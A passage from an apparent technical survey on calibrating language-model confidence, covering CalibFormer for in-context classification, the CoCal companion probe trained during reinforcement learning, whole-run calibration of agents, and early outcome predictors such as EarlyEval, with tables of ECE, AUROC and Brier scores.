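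This result concerns ranking, and the judge still has to learn from graded answers. Applying it to a third model with a different accuracy, without new grades, could make it miscalibrated even if it ranked answers just as well. Moving to harder or easier questions can do the same.

### A calibrator that uses the examples in the prompt

Prompts often include worked examples with their correct labels. Comparing the model's predictions on those examples with the labels shows how far to trust it on the task. If it gave each of ten predictions a confidence of 0.95 but got only six right, a confidence of 0.95 on the next question is probably too high. CalibFormer, the method in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, learns to use the examples to correct the confidence of any model.

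For each example, CalibFormer takes the model's two highest label probabilities. It also takes three numbers about the previous example: whether the prediction was right, the probability p of the correct label, and (1 − p)². A transformer with 12 layers and 610,000 weights uses this sequence to estimate the probability that the model's answer to the final question is right. A search then finds the temperature that gives the top label this probability. Changing the temperature doesn't change which label ranks first, so the model's choice stays the same.

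CalibFormer's training data came from three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b) and ten classification datasets. The loss excluded the first five positions in each prompt, which encouraged CalibFormer to use the evidence in the prompt instead of memorizing how hard each training task was. Randomly changing the models' temperatures and the labels exposed it to a wider range of miscalibration.

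The tests used four other models, each on eight new datasets except Gemini, which was tested on four. The ECE below is smoothed and doesn't depend on bins. The temperature column gives the result from the better of two ways to fit a temperature to the prompt's examples.

| Model | Uncorrected | Temperature | CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.257 | 0.091 | 0.072 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.102 | 0.073 | 0.049 |
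| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.209 | 0.075 | 0.055 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.122 | 0.067 | 0.045 |

CalibFormer has the lowest error for every model, including the hosted-only model, whose family was absent from training. But most of the improvement comes from having labelled examples. For Phi-4-mini, fitting a temperature to labelled examples lowers the error by 0.166, and CalibFormer lowers it by another 0.019. The transformer isn't essential either. Its ECE averaged 0.054 over the three open-weight models, compared with 0.057 for a logistic regression on summary statistics of the same predictions.

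Adding embeddings of the input text raised the ECE from 0.054 to 0.085. Shuffling the embeddings' dimensions during training, to stop CalibFormer from memorizing particular subjects, lowered it to 0.057. Information about a question's content can therefore make a calibrator worse on new tasks, which is also a risk for calibrators that use hidden states.

CalibFormer can worsen calibration when a model is already well calibrated. On a set of Amazon reviews, it raised Qwen3.5-9B's ECE from 0.049 to 0.054, and from 0.043 to 0.063 when the prompt contained examples similar to the question. It also did worse than temperature scaling for Phi-4-mini on When2Call, a test of when to use a tool (0.131 against 0.114). Its ability to learn from a few labels carries over between models, but it still needs labelled examples for every new task and works only for tasks with a fixed list of labels.

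### A companion for a model in training

A model also changes during its own training, so a probe fitted at one stage may not suit the next. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, train a probe on responses from the whole course of reinforcement learning. At each step, the model writes several responses to each mathematics problem and a program grades them. Their method, CoCal, reuses these responses to train the probe, a separate four-layer network called the companion.

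The companion takes as input the last-layer hidden state at the response's final token, concatenated with the average of the hidden states over all the response's tokens. It trains on the responses in the order the model wrote them, minimizing the squared difference between its confidence and each response's grade. This doesn't affect the model's own training.

After 120 training steps, the companion for Qwen3-8B had an average ECE of 0.096 and an AUROC of 0.896 on five mathematics tests. An identical network trained only on new responses from the finished model had an ECE of 0.120 and an AUROC of 0.872. These differences are small, and four of the five tests have at most 45 problems. On factual questions, the AUROC gap was wider, at 0.726 against 0.667. Ni and colleagues suggest that the companion benefits from seeing early mistakes that the finished model rarely makes.

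A second version of CoCal sets the target for right answers to the model's success rate on the problem and keeps 0 for wrong ones. If the model solves a problem 60% of the time and the companion cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones, the loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. This tendency towards underconfidence may partly explain this version's ECE of 0.104 on the factual questions, where accuracy was 31%, compared with 64% on mathematics. It can't be the whole explanation, because a network trained with the same targets on the finished model alone had an ECE of 0.176.

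To test transfer between stages, Ni and colleagues trained companions on responses up to one of three points in training and applied them to the model at the other two. Across the six combinations, ECE stayed between 0.092 and 0.119 and AUROC between 0.869 and 0.893. These conditions favour transfer because each version of the model is trained from the previous one, so its hidden states probably keep much of their meaning.

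Ni and colleagues also applied the companion to versions of Qwen3-8B trained with DCPO and RLCR, two other methods that teach the model to state its confidence. The companion improved both ECE and AUROC at all three stages of DCPO, but consistently did so only at the earliest stage of RLCR. RLCR has the model reason about its confidence after answering, and they suggest that this changes the hidden states more. Another possible reason is that RLCR's stated confidence became much better later in training, which left less to improve. By the end, its ECE on mathematics was 0.105, compared with 0.139 for DCPO. Both methods produced less accurate models than the one trained alongside CoCal, by 9.9 and 5.0 percentage points.

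### Confidence over a whole agent run

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, such as running commands and reading the output. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes calibration of the individual steps from calibration of the whole run, and calibrated steps don't guarantee a calibrated run. If a task takes ten steps that must all succeed, and each independently has a 95% chance of success, the run succeeds about 60% of the time. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) considers the last, average and lowest step confidence as scores for a run, but in this example all three would be 0.95. Multiplying the step confidences would give the right answer here, but it would be too low for an agent that can notice and undo its mistakes.

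*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) fits a calibrator to whole agent runs. Its method, HTC, computes 48 features from the token log-probabilities, such as how confidence changes between steps, and passes them to a logistic regression. The next table compares calibrators fitted on the test task with those fitted on another task. HLE is a set of extremely hard expert questions, and StrategyQA questions require several unstated reasoning steps.

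| Moved from | Tested on | ECE: fitted there | ECE: moved | AUROC: fitted there | AUROC: moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.082 | 0.070 | 0.729 | 0.732 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.102 | 0.304 | 0.706 | 0.629 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.055 | 0.028 | 0.665 | 0.689 |
| MMLU-Pro | MATH500 | 0.048 | 0.081 | 0.816 | 0.792 |
| MMLU-Pro | HLE | 0.031 | 0.504 | 0.644 | 0.645 |

A calibrator fitted on MMLU-Pro ranked answers just as well on HLE, but its probabilities were far too high because the agent probably solved only about a tenth of the HLE questions. That estimate comes from the Brier score of 0.090 for a calibrator fitted on HLE.

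On GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that require planning and tools, a calibrator trained on seven datasets together had a lower ECE than one fitted on GAIA itself (0.118 against 0.142) but a worse Brier score (0.245 against 0.233). That Brier score is barely better than the 0.25 from always giving a confidence of 0.5.

Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, tested whether hidden states improve on such features. Their probe averages the last-layer states at the end of each action, reduces the average to 64 dimensions, and applies logistic regression followed by Platt scaling. They tested three coding models of 6.7 to 14 billion parameters on Bash, SQL and Python tasks. These are the averages over the nine combinations of model and task type.

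| Predictor | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, recalibrated | 0.554 | 0.220 | 0.036 |
| HTC | 0.697 | 0.200 | 0.055 |
| Last-layer probe | 0.761 | 0.179 | 0.042 |

The probe had a higher AUROC than HTC in eight of the nine combinations. Token probability had the lowest ECE only because it hardly distinguishes between runs, so recalibration gives them all similar confidences. Mammen and colleagues trained and tested each probe on the same model and the same kind of task, so the probe's advantage may not carry over to a different model or kind of task.

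### Forecasts for an unfamiliar agent

Running an agent on a benchmark can cost hundreds of dollars, so it is useful to stop a run once its outcome is clear. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains one predictor of success and one of failure on other agents' runs. The predictors use the agent's actions, the resulting output and, where available, the reference solution, but no hidden states. Platt scaling turns their scores into confidences, and the run stops when either crosses a threshold.

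Checking confidence at every step and stopping when it reaches a threshold can itself cause overconfidence. Suppose 20 runs have a confidence of 0.9 at one checkpoint, 20 have it at a later one, and 18 succeed in each group, so the predictor is calibrated at both checkpoints. If the same 18 successful runs are in both groups but the two failures are different, a rule that stops each run when it first reaches 0.9 will stop 22 runs, of which only 82% succeed.

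An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that prompts the model and runs its commands. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, Shi and colleagues removed either the tested agent's model or its scaffold from the training data. At a confidence threshold of 0.85, 81.8% of the predicted successes were right with a new model, but 69.0% were right with a new scaffold, so the average confidence in the latter predictions was at least 16 points too high. Predicted failures were right more often, 88.0% of the time with a new model and 91.8% with a new scaffold.

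*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) examined a predictor of this design on 4,989 runs by ten models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems from GitHub. Cao held out one model at a time and used a threshold of 0.95. Average confidence was similar for predictions of success (0.966) and failure (0.961), but predictions of success were right 95% of the time and predictions of failure only 85%.

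Cao then adjusted the odds for each new model's actual success rate, the same correction used for label shift. This requires the true outcomes, so it can be used to diagnose an error but not to prevent it. The gap for predicted failures fell from 0.106 to 0.042, but by the paper's counts, nearly all of this drop comes from Gemini 3 Pro, whose test runs were all labeled "success". For the other nine models together, the gap was about 0.04 before the adjustment and hardly changed.

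The predictor's errors were similar for most new models. When one predictor scored two new models, the median difference between their adjusted gaps was 0.018 for successes and 0.039 for failures. Two larger errors, which an average over all models would have hidden, persisted whichever other model Cao left out of training. The predictor overestimated its accuracy by about 0.14 when it forecast success for GPT-5-mini, and by about 0.11 when it forecast failure for Claude Opus 4.6.

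Neither error clearly reappeared on TerminalBench, but the test was weak. The predictor never forecast success for GPT-5-mini with enough confidence to stop a run. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 45 predicted failures gave a gap of 0.062, with an interval from −0.109 to 0.256. Cao also kept the scaffold fixed on TerminalBench, so the audit doesn't test the change that caused the most problems in Shi and colleagues' study.

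### Who can use these methods

Thermometer, CoCal and the action probe need hidden states, which are available to a model's developer and to anyone who runs an open-weight model. HTC and CalibFormer need only log-probabilities. The experiments obtained these from GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash, but *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* cites limited access to log-probabilities as one reason for testing only one proprietary model. CalibFormer also worked with probabilities estimated from 20 sampled labels, though this requires many more calls to the model.

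A judge like that of Kapoor and colleagues needs only the text of questions and answers, and EarlyEval needs only a record of the agent's run. So both can work with a hosted model whose probabilities are unavailable, if someone has graded enough past answers or runs.

The hidden-state results here come from models with at most 70 billion parameters, none newer than Qwen3 from 2025. Cao's audit included stronger models such as Claude Opus 4.6, but these are also well behind the strongest of December 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders can test a text-based judge on those models, but only their developers could test a final-layer calibrator.
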